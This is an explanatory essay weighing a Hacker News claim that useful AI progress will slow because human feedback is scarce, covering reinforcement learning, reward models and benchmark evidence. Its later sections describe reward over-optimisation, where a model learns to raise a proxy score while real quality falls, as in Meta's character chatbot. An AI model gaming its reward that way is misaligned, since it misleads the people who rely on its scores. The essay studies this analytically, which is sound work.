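# Will useful AI progress slow down while frontier models keep improving? The case for human feedback as the bottleneck

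## What is the claim that useful AI progress will slow?

Large language models are programs that learn from very large bodies of text to write, answer questions, produce code and, more recently, carry out long pieces of work with software tools. Frontier models are the most capable general ones at any given date. Developers compare them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and scores have climbed steeply for several years. The forecast is that frontier models will keep improving, but mostly on tasks that a program can mark. Useful progress, meaning improvement in finished work that people or firms want and can rely on, would lag because it depends on people judging the output, which is slow.

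A user named 827a made the forecast in this form in early August 2026, in a comment on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. The comment is pseudonymous, carries no authority and offers no data. More careful writers share several of its premises, though the slowdown and its date are 827a's own addition. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that for most work other than coding, the data a model would need for practice will appear only once firms put models to work. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, points to the supply chain of companies that now build practice tasks to teach models one office skill after another.

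### How developers train a model

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer feeds the model an enormous amount of text and adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts the next fragment of a word well. All later training is called post-training. In *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, Newport compares pretraining to building a car and post-training to souping it up, and adds that the gains from post-training have been much narrower.

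In reinforcement learning (RL), one kind of post-training, the model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt gets a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If a program can do the scoring, developers call the rewards verifiable. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described RL on verifiable rewards as the major new training stage of 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025). Models that practised on mathematics and code puzzles began to break problems into intermediate steps without being shown how.

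Not every task allows this. Karpathy gave three conditions in another passage, which Willison (2025) had posted a month earlier: the model must be able to start over, make many attempts, and have each one rewarded automatically. If a task is checkable, attempts can be rewarded quickly and cheaply. The standard example is code that comes with tests, and another is a formal proof.

Scores can instead come from human feedback, which is people's judgements of a model's output: ratings, choices between two answers, corrections, and decisions to accept or reject. Since people can't rate millions of attempts by hand, developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these judgements, and use its predictions as the scores.

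Distillation means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Companies do this on a commercial scale. Willison (2026) quoted a press report that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had told investors that distillation accounted for 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue and that the company had since cut the practice back. Willison roughly estimated that rival developers had spent over half a billion dollars on it in a single quarter. A specialised model is trained or adapted for a single field or product and is often smaller than a frontier model.

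### The comment and its five premises

827a posted in a thread about a paper on benchmarks. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) examined 60 of them and found that nearly half had saturated, meaning they no longer separate the best models from each other. Some users took this as a sign that language models had stopped improving. Others pointed out that benchmarks saturate because one model after another reaches the top of the scale.

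827a took neither side, describing themselves as very bullish on AI but dating a plateau to Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026. 827a thought the gains since then had come from tasks that are easy to verify and repeat, from tuning to benchmarks, and from better harnesses (the software that gives a model tools and keeps track of its work). But the models' prose had become so much harder to read that 827a found them awkward even for emails. 827a predicted that frontier models would quickly improve beyond anything most people can use, with an occasional headline about a theorem or a drug. Most people would turn to smaller models closer to human needs, which would take much longer to improve. Useful progress would therefore slow and "become more linear" from the fourth quarter of 2026, moving at the pace at which paying customers approve work such as a website built with React, a common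 programming toolkit for web pages.

Laid out as an argument, that gives five premises:

1. Recent gains lie mostly in checkable tasks.
2. Most economic value lies in other tasks.
3. Most people will use smaller specialised models, perhaps distilled from frontier models.
4. Specialised models improve through human feedback in their own field.
5. That feedback arrives at a roughly fixed rate.

827a did not number the premises. Premise 2 comes from a follow-up comment in the thread. 827a never states premise 5 outright, but the word "linear" makes little sense without it.

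### Why the conclusion needs all five

Premise 1 is that recent gains have been uneven across kinds of work. If they had been even, each new frontier model would write better contracts and lesson plans as well as better code, and there would be no gap to explain. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* supports the premise. It reports that code and mathematics have gained more than fuzzier fields such as writing and consulting, which offer no clean measure to train against. How long this lasts depends on two questions that Toner raises in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*: where else a program can grade answers to hard problems, and how much gains in the graded areas spill over into the rest. The premise would no longer hold if programs could grade work in many more areas or if the gains spilled over widely.

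The argument needs premise 2 because checkable work such as coding also has economic value. If most economic value were in checkable tasks, progress on those tasks would be useful progress. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) compares 43 benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with all 1,016 occupations in the US labour market. It finds that the development of agents (models that use tools over many steps) centres on programming, while labour and economic value are concentrated elsewhere. *Remote Labor Index* (2025) similarly reports that agent benchmarks cover only a small fraction of the remote work economy. These findings show what developers choose to test, but not how much of the remaining work a program could mark if someone built the test. *Remote Labor Index* also cites earlier research in which models performed nearly as well as humans on specific tasks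 in writing, web search and administration, which counts somewhat against the idea that only checkable skills improve.

If both premises are true, they establish only a current gap between test scores and usefulness. To predict a slowdown, 827a must also show that useful progress is separate from frontier progress and slower. Premise 3 is meant to show this, but if most people keep using frontier models directly, how fast specialised models improve hardly matters.

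Some evidence suggests that people settle for models below the frontier. Raffel, in *When will language models be good enough?*, asks whether a model needs to settle open mathematical conjectures to provide a taco recipe. Tunguz, in *Model release exhaustion*, reports that 84 per cent of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models, comes from models below the state of the art. The six models that produce most of it deliver about 77 per cent of frontier performance at 2.5 per cent of the price of Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models. OpenRouter's customers chose a service that makes switching easy, so they may care more about price than most users do. The larger problem is that these figures don't show people moving to models built for their field, since a cheap model need not be specialised.

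Raffel's essay contains a point against the forecast. He notes many reports that recent models which anyone can download and run on modest home hardware are nearly as useful for coding as the frontier models of late 2025. If that's right, small models trail the frontier by about a year, and as long as that gap stays constant, they improve as fast as the frontier does. This may not hold outside coding, where work is often harder to check. 827a's own company doesn't fit premise 3 either. In a comment of 9 October, 827a (2026) wrote that the company gladly pays about $200 per engineer per month for the best tools and would not pay $50 for tools nearly as good. This is only one company buying for software engineers, but a forecast that most people will drift to smaller models should account for customers like it.

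Distillation is a problem for premise 4. A better frontier model is a better teacher, so a distilled model can improve with each new teacher without new human ratings. The premise holds only if the teacher lacks the specialised part of the skill. *Large language models are general but not that general* gives some reason to think the teacher often lacks it. To give a model knowledge of a new field, developers collect text from that field, clean it, remove duplicates and paraphrase it. To teach it a skill such as using a web browser, they build many simulated environments in which it can practise a narrow set of tasks. People need far less training material, perhaps because they learn continuously from feedback. Preparing the text and environments takes slow human labour, but much of it is engineering that a developer can buy in advance, without waiting for customers to judge the results.

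The prediction also depends on a fixed rate. If $f$ useful judgements arrive each month and each improves the model by $g$ on average, the model improves by $g \times f$ a month. When both stay constant, progress follows a straight line, as 827a predicts. The line bends upwards if $f$ grows with the number of users, or if $g$ rises because the learner needs less data to reach a given level (better sample efficiency). Even a straight line can be steep, so useful progress slows only if $g \times f$ is below the recent monthly gain. 827a gave no figure for any of these quantities and no reason why the change should come in the fourth quarter.

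The argument depends on all five premises being true. If someone gave each premise an 80 per cent chance and treated them as independent, the chance that all five are true would be only about one in three. The right figure would be somewhat higher because the premises aren't independent. For example, a person who accepts premise 1 will probably find premise 4 easier to accept. Even if the argument fails, useful progress could slow for some other reason.

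### The replies

The sharpest reply in the thread challenged the assumption of a fixed rate. Yopolo wrote that Anthropic and its competitors already run the largest feedback loop on the planet, with millions of people marking answers thumbs up or thumbs down, and that firms now building AI into their business software may soon send feedback too. On this view, $f$ is already huge and will grow. 827a answered that Yopolo was treating capability as a single scale and had skipped the word "useful". That is a fair complaint about the quotation, but it doesn't answer the objection. A better defence would have been that a casual user's thumbs-up carries much less information than a specialist's correction, so millions of thumbs-ups might not make up for a shortage of specialist corrections.

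Another user, cracell, reported the opposite experience with recent models, with gains beyond anything expected for years. These gains were in Ruby, TypeScript and Python, on large existing codebases as well as small tools. 827a replied that coding is as easy to verify and repeat as mathematics, and that the forecast concerned the more general tasks that make up the vast majority of economic value. This reply is consistent with premise 1, but it changes the forecast slightly, because people pay for and rely on software, and the original example of slow human approval was a website.

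A third user agreed with 827a about Opus, complaining that its code comments were full of incomprehensible phrases and that the model had become worse to use even where it was technically better. These reports are weak evidence, since each describes one person's work with a different mix of models.

### Three readings of "slow"

827a also gave the example of a new drug, arguing that inventing one isn't useful progress because the drug industry already has more ideas than it can pursue. In 827a's view, the useful part comes later, when people show that the drug is safe and effective in humans and then manufacture it. 827a doubted that AI would ever shorten the path from idea to prescription to about a year.

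This may well be right, but it is a different argument from the one in the five premises, which are only about feedback used to train models. A drug candidate waiting for a clinical trial is held up by the trial, and better feedback during the model's training would not shorten the wait. The website example is ambiguous in the same way. A customer's approval of a site can be a training signal, which helps the developer make the next model better, or a sign-off, which lets this site go live.

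At least three different situations could therefore lie behind a report that useful progress is slow. Imagine a bakery that wants a website.

- **Weaker models.** The model produces a site that passes every automatic test and still puts customers off, because no program could score what customers like. A model with better training would fix this.
- **Later human steps.** The model produces an excellent site in an afternoon, and the owner then takes three weeks to confirm the prices, check the allergen list and approve the design. A better model would save almost none of that time.
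- **Slow adoption.** The model could produce an excellent site, but nobody at the bakery has tried it, and the bakery goes on paying an agency.

Human feedback plays the role 827a gives it only under the weaker-models reading. Patel holds a version of that reading and dismisses the slow-adoption explanation as "cope". He argues that an AI with the abilities of a skilled worker would be easier to take on than a new employee, since it could read a firm's messages and files in minutes. Yopolo describes firms that are still building AI into their software, which points more towards slow adoption.

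Evidence can also distinguish these readings, because they predict different things. If models are weaker outside checkable tasks, their first drafts in those fields should improve little from one release to the next. If later human steps are the limit, first drafts should keep getting better while work piles up for reviewers, regulators and clients. If adoption is slow, the gap between firms that use the models heavily and everyone else should widen.

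## Why do models improve fastest on checkable tasks, and do those gains carry over?

If models are weaker outside checkable tasks, the reason is probably how developers train them. Reinforcement learning with automatic checks requires a program that can distinguish good attempts from bad ones thousands of times an hour, and nobody has written one for most kinds of work. The lack of such programs would matter little if training a model on code also made it better at work without automatic checks, such as drafting a lease.

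### How a model learns from passes and fails

Suppose a developer wants a model to write better code. One practice task asks for a function that takes a date and returns the day of the week. The developer also writes a checker, a short program that runs the function on twenty dates and records a pass only if all twenty answers are right. Training repeats the same cycle on this task and on many thousands of others:

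1. The model makes several separate attempts at the task. They differ because the model chooses each fragment of a word partly at random.
2. The checker gives each attempt a 1 for a pass or a 0 for a fail.
3. The training software compares each score with the average for the group.
4. The software adjusts the model's internal numbers, so that the choices in above-average attempts become more likely and the choices in below-average attempts become less likely.

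A widely used formula for the comparison comes from group relative policy optimisation, a method that the Chinese developer DeepSeek published in 2024. If attempt $i$ has the score $r_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the group's mean score and $s$ is the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. The advantage sets the direction and the size of the push in step 4.

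If the model makes eight attempts and two pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each pass then has an advantage of $0.75 / 0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each failure has $-0.25 / 0.433 \approx -0.58$. If only one attempt had passed, its advantage would have been about +2.65, so a rare success gets a stronger push than a common one. Every word fragment in a passing attempt gets the same push, including any detours. Over many tasks, useful steps appear in passing attempts more often than detours do, so the detours tend to become less common.

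If all eight attempts fail, the mean is 0, so every score equals the mean and every advantage is 0. (The software adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) The model then learns nothing from the task. The same happens if all eight pass. If the model succeeds on a fraction $q$ of its attempts, the chance that a group of eight contains both a pass and a fail is $1 - q^8 - (1-q)^8$. That is about 90 per cent when $q$ is 25 per cent, 8 per cent when $q$ is 1 per cent, and under 1 per cent when $q$ is 0.1 per cent.

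This is why a model needs some skill before this kind of training can help it. Pretraining supplies most of that skill, and developers can add worked examples or begin with easier tasks. They can also have the model make more attempts. At a success rate of one in a thousand, 1,000 attempts have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one pass. But this is practical only when attempts are quick to check. If a lawyer needed half an hour to grade each draft of a lease, grading 1,000 drafts would take 500 hours.

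The checker also measures only what it was written to measure. A clean function and a tangled one both score 1 if they return the right days, so training reinforces both equally. An extreme example comes from Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs so that a program can verify every step. According to the blogger thezvi, in *AI #196*, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859, and Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000. A program can check and count those lines, but it can't measure whether a mathematician who reads them will understand why the result is true.

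The early gains from this training were largest, as expected, in fields with easily verified answers. In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl described striking gains in these fields in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, and noted that they had come largely without bigger training runs. The best score on FrontierMath, a set of problems that take experts hours or days, rose from about 10 to about 25 per cent within the year.

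By mid-2026 the same pattern had appeared in long tasks. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, looked at how AI companies use agents internally. Its *June 2026 progress report* states that agents completed software projects that would take an expert days or weeks when progress was easy to verify, such as searching for security holes or making a program run faster. They were significantly weaker on tasks that required strategic judgement, stealth or a good understanding of an adversary. A lack of checks may not fully explain this weakness, since developers also have little reason to train models in stealth.

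### Walking, hammering and office work

Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, offered a broader explanation in November 2026. He borrowed it from robotics, where the "sim-to-real gap" is the difference between a simulated world and the real one.

The robotics company Figure used reinforcement learning to teach a virtual robot to walk, fitting years of simulated practice into a few hours. The trained model then worked on a real robot without any adjustment. Researchers who tried to teach a robot to hammer a nail in the same way had much less success. The head of another robotics company told Lee's colleague Kai Williams that the floor is easy to simulate because it "doesn't do anything". A hammer shifts and rubs in the hand, and if the simulation gets those forces slightly wrong, the robot may learn a technique that works only in the simulation.

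Lee thinks that Go, programming and mathematics, like walking, can be simulated accurately. AlphaZero, a program from Google's DeepMind, became superhuman at Go by playing millions of games against itself, which worked because a practice game follows the same rules as a real one. Python code behaves the same way in training as in a company's product, and a proof that the proof checker Lean accepts will probably satisfy human mathematicians too. But almost every office profession involves dealing with other people, whom Lee considers almost impossible to simulate. He therefore doubts that AI will disrupt law, finance or architecture in 2027 as it disrupted software in 2026.

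His argument differs from the simpler claim that a program can't mark office work. Hammering is easy to mark, since the nail either goes in or it doesn't, but the problem is the practice world. A program could also easily record the outcome of a sales call, but the model can't start the call over, as Karpathy's condition requires. Some of the work that 827a would call uncheckable probably has this kind of problem, which a better grader wouldn't fix.

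A robotics experiment at MIT measured the gap between simulated and real performance. Four AI agents designed robots for an obstacle course and tested them in 16,427 simulated runs, according to the Russian news report *ИИ спроектировал роботов для реальной полосы препятствий* (2026). The researchers then built 135 of the designs that had passed. Only 66 per cent coped with the real obstacles, even though the team had tuned the simulator on real measurements and video. Tyres slipped, joints came apart and gears disengaged.

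When a robot failed, its agent received a video of the attempt and could change both the robot and the simulator's settings. The success rate on the two easier levels of difficulty then rose from 73 to 93 per cent. Real feedback was scarce, since the team spent about 240 hours building the robots, but even a small amount helped a lot because it also corrected the simulation. In terms of the earlier formula $g \times f$, the gain per judgement $g$ can be large even when the number of judgements $f$ is small. However, rubber and gears follow fixed laws, and a simulator of clients or juries might need far more correction.

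### A census of improvement loops

If verification decides where models improve, researchers should have built self-improving systems mainly in fields with cheap checks. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves*, counted such systems to find out. They looked for closed loops, in which a system studies its own failures, changes its training data, its software or its model, and then faces a test that decides whether the change helped. They found 55 loops across 22 fields, and placed each field on a ladder according to how its main practical benchmark verifies an answer:

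1. a program runs tests or looks for an exact match;
2. a simulation gives the result;
3. someone reproduces a published result;
4. someone carries out a procedure with a physical instrument;
5. an expert applies a rubric (a written list of criteria), with no single right answer.

Of the 55 loops, 53 were on the first three rungs. The other two were a robotic manipulation loop on rung 4 and a law loop on rung 5, which covered only the narrow task of classifying criminal charges. The total had more than doubled in August 2026 with the addition of 33 loops, none above rung 2. Eight fields had no loops before August and still had none afterward.

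Tan and colleagues used scores from subject exams to test a competing explanation, that loops appear wherever models are already good. Models score between 67.8 and 80.8 in economics, clinical decision support, law, history and philosophy, which all sit on rung 5. That is about as well as they score in many fields that have loops. Robotic manipulation has a loop, although models score only 12.8 there. Across the fields with exam scores, those where models were more capable did tend to have more loops (a correlation of 0.64, where 1 would be a perfect match). That correlation fell to 0.45, which could be chance, after the analysis allowed for each field's rung. The correlation between rung and loops was still −0.67 after the analysis allowed for capability.

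This supports the idea that verification matters, but it doesn't rule out capability as a factor. Only 17 fields had exam scores, so a rough 95 per cent interval around the 0.45 runs from just below zero to 0.77, and the interval around the other figure, ignoring its sign, runs from 0.26 to 0.87. The intervals overlap too much to show which factor matters more.

In six paired comparisons, models scored 35 to 83 points lower on a field's practical work than on its exams, though five of the pairs compare different models and the humanities figure is old. Models that pass law exams may still be poor at legal work, in which case law lacks loops partly because the models aren't good enough. The ladder has a weakness too, because Tan and colleagues assigned the rungs themselves and gave each field a single rung based on one benchmark, though most fields mix several kinds of work. The charge-classification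 loop, for example, uses a checkable task from an otherwise uncheckable profession.

The census also counts loops rather than measuring how quickly each field improves. Researchers build experiments where they are cheap, and companies can run loops that they never publish. Most importantly for the forecast, a model might improve at law without any legal loop if what it learns from code and mathematics carries over.

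### Judgement in AI research

The best-known measure of AI progress could not show whether gains carried over to other work, because for years it contained only checkable tasks. METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete at a stated success rate, had been doubling every few months. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own list of ways its tasks differed from real work. A program could score all of them, none involved working with or against other agents, and very few included a penalty for mistakes. In April 2026 Understanding AI made a similar point about AI benchmarks in general. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated in a 5 November report on Anthropic that the company's models were improving at nearly twice their earlier pace on well-defined tasks, but warned again that an index built from easily verified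 tasks might overstate the real improvement.

Two weeks later, METR published a broader test, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which evaluated public models on work relevant to speeding up AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, including two that depended on judgement.

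In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems. METR's researchers, who scored the designs, considered none of them useful. Designing evaluations is close to METR's daily work, so the researchers knew what a useful design looked like. In the other, models had to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. That second weakness also matters for whether AI graders can replace human ones.

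Both results favour premise 1, though the first is hard to interpret without a human comparison. Good evaluations are difficult to invent, and a researcher's first draft might often fail the same review. The zero would be more informative if we also knew what share of human proposals the same staff judged useful when they didn't know who wrote each one. The philosophy result is easier to interpret because it includes a comparison with people, but scoring arguments is a small and unusual part of professional judgement. Both results also describe models at a single date, while the forecast is about how fast they improve. To measure that, METR would have to give the same tasks to several generations of models.

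OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents inside the company finish research tasks on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. The breakdown by type of work doesn't fit the simple version of premise 1. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports success rates of 69 per cent for communication tasks, 58 per cent for analytical tasks and 43 per cent for building research infrastructure.

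Code does not come first, as it would if skill simply followed checkability. The coding tasks may have been harder, since code that serves millions of users has to fit into a large existing system. Failures may also be easier to see in code. A broken server gets noticed within minutes, but a vague message may pass as a success because nobody traces the misunderstanding back to it. If so, scores in fields without good checks are too high. TechRadar also reports that the agents still struggle with research judgement and planning experiments.

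Even in AI research, where much of the work is code, skill on benchmarks carries over only in part. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares company records with METR's chart of the task lengths models can handle. At an 80 per cent success rate, the chart gives about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026. The company data give about nine minutes at Google and, after Naam's adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI. He attributes the gap to machine-scored benchmarks, which favour clear-cut tasks over messy ones.

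The gap is probably smaller than it looks. METR measures a task by how long it takes a generally skilled programmer, and an expert who already knows the field can be up to ten times faster. METR's four hours is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes, so this difference in speed alone could explain much of the gap at OpenAI, though less of it at Google. Naam's ratios of 33 and 41 are larger because he compares the company data with an extrapolation to newer models rather than with METR's measured value.

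### Office documents

GDPval, a benchmark OpenAI released in autumn 2025, is the best evidence that models also improve quickly outside checkable tasks. Professionals from fields such as mechanical engineering, social work and real estate supplied tasks from their own work. A model receives a task description with supporting files and has to produce a finished document. For instance, it might receive a spreadsheet of purchase orders and have to list likely data entry errors. People from the same occupation then compare the model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. The score is the share of tasks on which they judge the model's work to be at least as good.

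Lee reports that Claude Opus 4.1 had the best score at release, 47.6 per cent, and that the best models a year later scored more than 85 per cent. So the share of tasks on which the professional's version was better fell from 52.4 per cent to under 15. No program can mark a social worker's report as right or wrong, yet models improved very quickly on such documents, which is strong evidence against the view that only checkable skills improve.

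We can't tell from the score why the models improved. Practice on code and mathematics may have taught them habits that help with any document, such as checking figures and following instructions to the end. The gains would then have carried over from checkable tasks. Or developers may instead have trained them directly on office tasks, with expert rubrics and the practice environments that Patel describes. That would mean that each kind of document needs its own training material, as 827a's argument requires, but also that developers can produce the material quickly enough to raise scores sharply within a year.

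GDPval also leaves out a large part of office work. The model gets a clear request and all the files it needs. It doesn't have to find out that the client wants something different from what they asked for, persuade a colleague to share missing figures, or deal with the consequences of its advice. The comparison happens soon after the work is done, so a contract mistake that would surface only in a dispute two years later may not count against the model. Lee compares these omissions to the hammer example.

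Models do less well on tasks graded with expert rubrics. ByteDance's research group Seed built *Xpertbench* (2026), a set of 1,346 tasks in areas including finance, law, education and healthcare. Experts wrote a rubric for each task, usually with 15 to 40 pass-or-fail points, and gave more weight to the important ones. An AI judge scored the responses, using expert gradings as examples. The best of the twelve models tested scored 66 per cent, and the average was about 55.

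The scores of 85 and 66 are not directly comparable. *Xpertbench* scores a response against an expert's list, whereas GDPval scores it against another person's work, and a professional might not get full marks from the list either. ByteDance's team also chose tasks that models found hard, and tested older models such as Claude Opus 4.6. The differences between fields are more informative. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, scored 84.65 per cent in finance and 42.84 per cent in science and engineering. Science and engineering seem to have more tasks with right answers than finance does, so here too checkability is a poor guide to which field models score higher in.

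Even this benchmark leaves out the work that is hardest to check. The team kept only tasks with clear criteria for success and dropped those that depended on personal preference. They would have excluded tasks judged by whether a eulogy suits the person who died or a shop's website appeals to its customers.

### Whole projects and errands

Remote Labor Index tests agents on complete freelance projects. People compare an agent's work with a paid freelancer's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version. At the index's release in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on only 2.5 per cent of projects. That figure is too old to describe today's models, but it can be compared with the best GDPval score from almost the same time, which was 47.6 per cent.

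Part of the gap arises because the success rates of a project's parts multiply. Suppose a project has ten parts, the client rejects it if any part is bad, and the agent gets each part right 70 per cent of the time. If the parts are independent, the whole project succeeds about 3 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent on each part, it succeeds about 60 per cent of the time. The example is simplified, but it complicates the forecast because it shows how steady progress on the parts can go almost unnoticed by clients for a long time and then become useful rather suddenly.

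Newer evidence comes from ShellBench, a benchmark of everyday tasks described in UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, which relays a TechCrunch article. Agents carry out personal tasks using simulated emails, calendars, receipts and chats, some of which are out of date or fraudulent. Leading agents failed more than a third of their attempts. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all three identical runs of a task less than half the time. Agents failed to allow for a school pickup in 79.5 per cent of cases, and in another task they recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments 40.3 per cent of the time.

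These models program much better than most people, so their skill has clearly not carried over in full. But a program can easily detect a clash between a meeting and a school pick-up once someone has thought to look for it. The agents had trouble noticing a requirement that nobody had stated. Now that a benchmark scores this, developers can train on similar tasks, and this weakness may not last. Ordinary life has very many unstated requirements, though, and a model that learns to account for school pick-ups may still miss others, such as feeding the dog.

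### Has writing become worse?

827a claimed that the newer models' prose had become harder to read, not just that it had fallen behind. This could happen because every update changes internal numbers that the model uses for all its work, so practice on code can alter how it writes an email. If the checker looks only at whether the code runs, nothing in its score discourages terse, jargon-filled sentences. Developers know this and add other training to keep the prose pleasant, but they have to decide how much effort to put into it.

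The evidence that AI writing has become worse is thin and consists mostly of complaints like those in the Hacker News thread. thezvi wrote in November 2026 that AIs "remain remarkably bad" at writing, but that describes a lasting weakness rather than a decline. The GDPval scores are weak evidence against a decline, since many of the tasks call for prose and professionals would presumably have marked the documents down if the writing had become much worse. Still, a reader may accept stiff sentences in a report if the analysis is sound, and object to the same sentences in a personal email.

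A fair test would be inexpensive. Someone could give Claude Opus 4.6 and its successors the same few hundred requests for emails, explanations and code comments, then ask readers which text they would rather receive, without telling them which model wrote each one. The readers should also answer questions about what they read, since people sometimes prefer a fluent text that they understand less well.

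## How much human feedback does a model need, and how fast can people supply it?

In a blind reading test, readers choose which of two emails they prefer. Developers have trained models on choices like these for years, partly because most people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to score either one out of ten. 827a's forecast assumes that people supply these judgements at a fixed rate. Whether the need for them would slow progress depends on how many a model needs and how much the supply grows when developers pay for more.

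### From choices to a score

Suppose a firm wants a model that builds websites for small shops. The firm writes a brief for a bakery, has the model produce two sites, and asks someone which is better. After thousands of choices like this, it trains a reward model that gives any site a score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. If sites A and B have the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

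$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

With scores of 2 and 1, the predicted chance that someone picks the higher-scoring site is $1/(1 + e^{-1}) \approx 73$ per cent. Only the difference matters, so scores of 12 and 11 give the same prediction. Training adjusts the reward model's internal numbers to make the choices people made as probable as possible. If someone picks the site with the lower score, training raises that site's score and lowers the other's.

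The reward model can then score the website model's attempts at each new brief, so reinforcement learning can proceed as it would with an automatic checker.

### When the score rises and quality falls

The reward model is only an imperfect estimate of what people like. If the raters happened to prefer sites with large photographs, for example, the reward model may overrate photographs, and the website model, which is trained to raise that score, may learn to build slow pages with almost nothing else on them. When the score keeps rising while real quality falls, this is called over-optimisation.

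Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, gave the classic measurement. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a large reward model as a stand-in for people. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimised against the smaller ones and watched what happened to the large one's score, which counted as true quality. True quality rose at first and then fell. In one method, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score, true quality followed

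$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. With the made-up values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, quality peaks at $d = 2$ and is back where it started at $d = 4$. More comparisons gave a better result and less over-optimisation, but below about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance.

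Methods that train a model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model, also have this problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found much the same rise and fall in them.

Meta later ran into over-optimisation in a product with millions of users. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters in chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For version 12, a reward model trained on user conversations scored the new answers above the old ones 70.7 per cent of the time, compared with typically 50 to 65 per cent for successful versions. But in a week-long test on real users, active users engaged with the characters 2.9 per cent less. A second reward model, trained on conversations with internal testers, had scored the new answers higher only 43.7 per cent of the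 time. Meta now treats a gap between the two models' results as a warning, and aims for new answers to score higher about 60 per cent of the time.

So a developer with too few judgements needs more or better ones, because it can't make up for the shortage just by training harder against those it has.

### Demonstrations, rubrics and practice environments

A choice between two answers provides very little information, since it doesn't show what was wrong with the rejected one. Developers therefore increasingly pay experts for other kinds of work. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes contractors who design tasks, write full solutions and specify how to score an attempt. An accountant might prepare a tax return with an explanation of each step, which the model can learn to imitate, or write a rubric for grading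 other returns.

An RL environment also gives the model a place to practise. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, give the example of a copy of Airbnb with realistic listings and prices. One task is to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for given dates. The model uses the site by clicking and typing, and a grader checks its final answer. One such environment can support hundreds of tasks.

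These forms get much more training out of an expert's hour. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000 each, according to Barber and Denain. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes that a model attempts a task 64 times per training run and that the developer uses the task in five runs, for a total of 320 graded attempts. The expert's work then costs about 60 cents to $6 per graded attempt. Mechanize sells expensive tasks, so it has an interest in concluding that cheap ones are a false economy, but the example shows why counting human judgements one by one can be misleading.

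Tasks become less useful as the model improves. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested discarding a task once the model passes it about 70 per cent of the time. The replacement has to be harder, and writing it probably takes a more skilled expert or more hours.

### How many people does it take to show that a website is better?

827a's example was a website that a customer has to approve. Suppose a firm has trained a new version of its model. To find out whether people prefer the new version's sites, it shows them pairs of sites built from the same brief, one by each version. If there is no difference, the new version should win half the time.

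The firm has to decide how often it is willing to be wrong. A common standard allows a 5 per cent chance of reporting a difference where none exists (5 per cent significance) and requires an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one (80 per cent power). If the new version's true win rate is $p$, the number of comparisons needed is about

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

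where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values of the normal distribution that correspond to the two standards. The hours below assume that someone needs 15 minutes to try both sites properly, and the costs assume pay of $80 an hour.

| True win rate of the new version | Comparisons | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 194 | 49 | $3,900 |
| 55% | 783 | 196 | $15,700 |
| 52% | 4,900 | 1,225 | $98,000 |

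The numerator hardly changes, so the number of judgements needed depends almost entirely on the margin $p - 0.5$. The formula squares this margin, so halving the improvement quadruples the judgements needed. If the firm has 200 hours of judging a month, it can confirm a five-point gain every month but a two-point gain only about twice a year. If improvements shrink as the sites get better, a fixed supply of judgements would slow confirmed progress, which is worse than the linear progress that 827a predicted.

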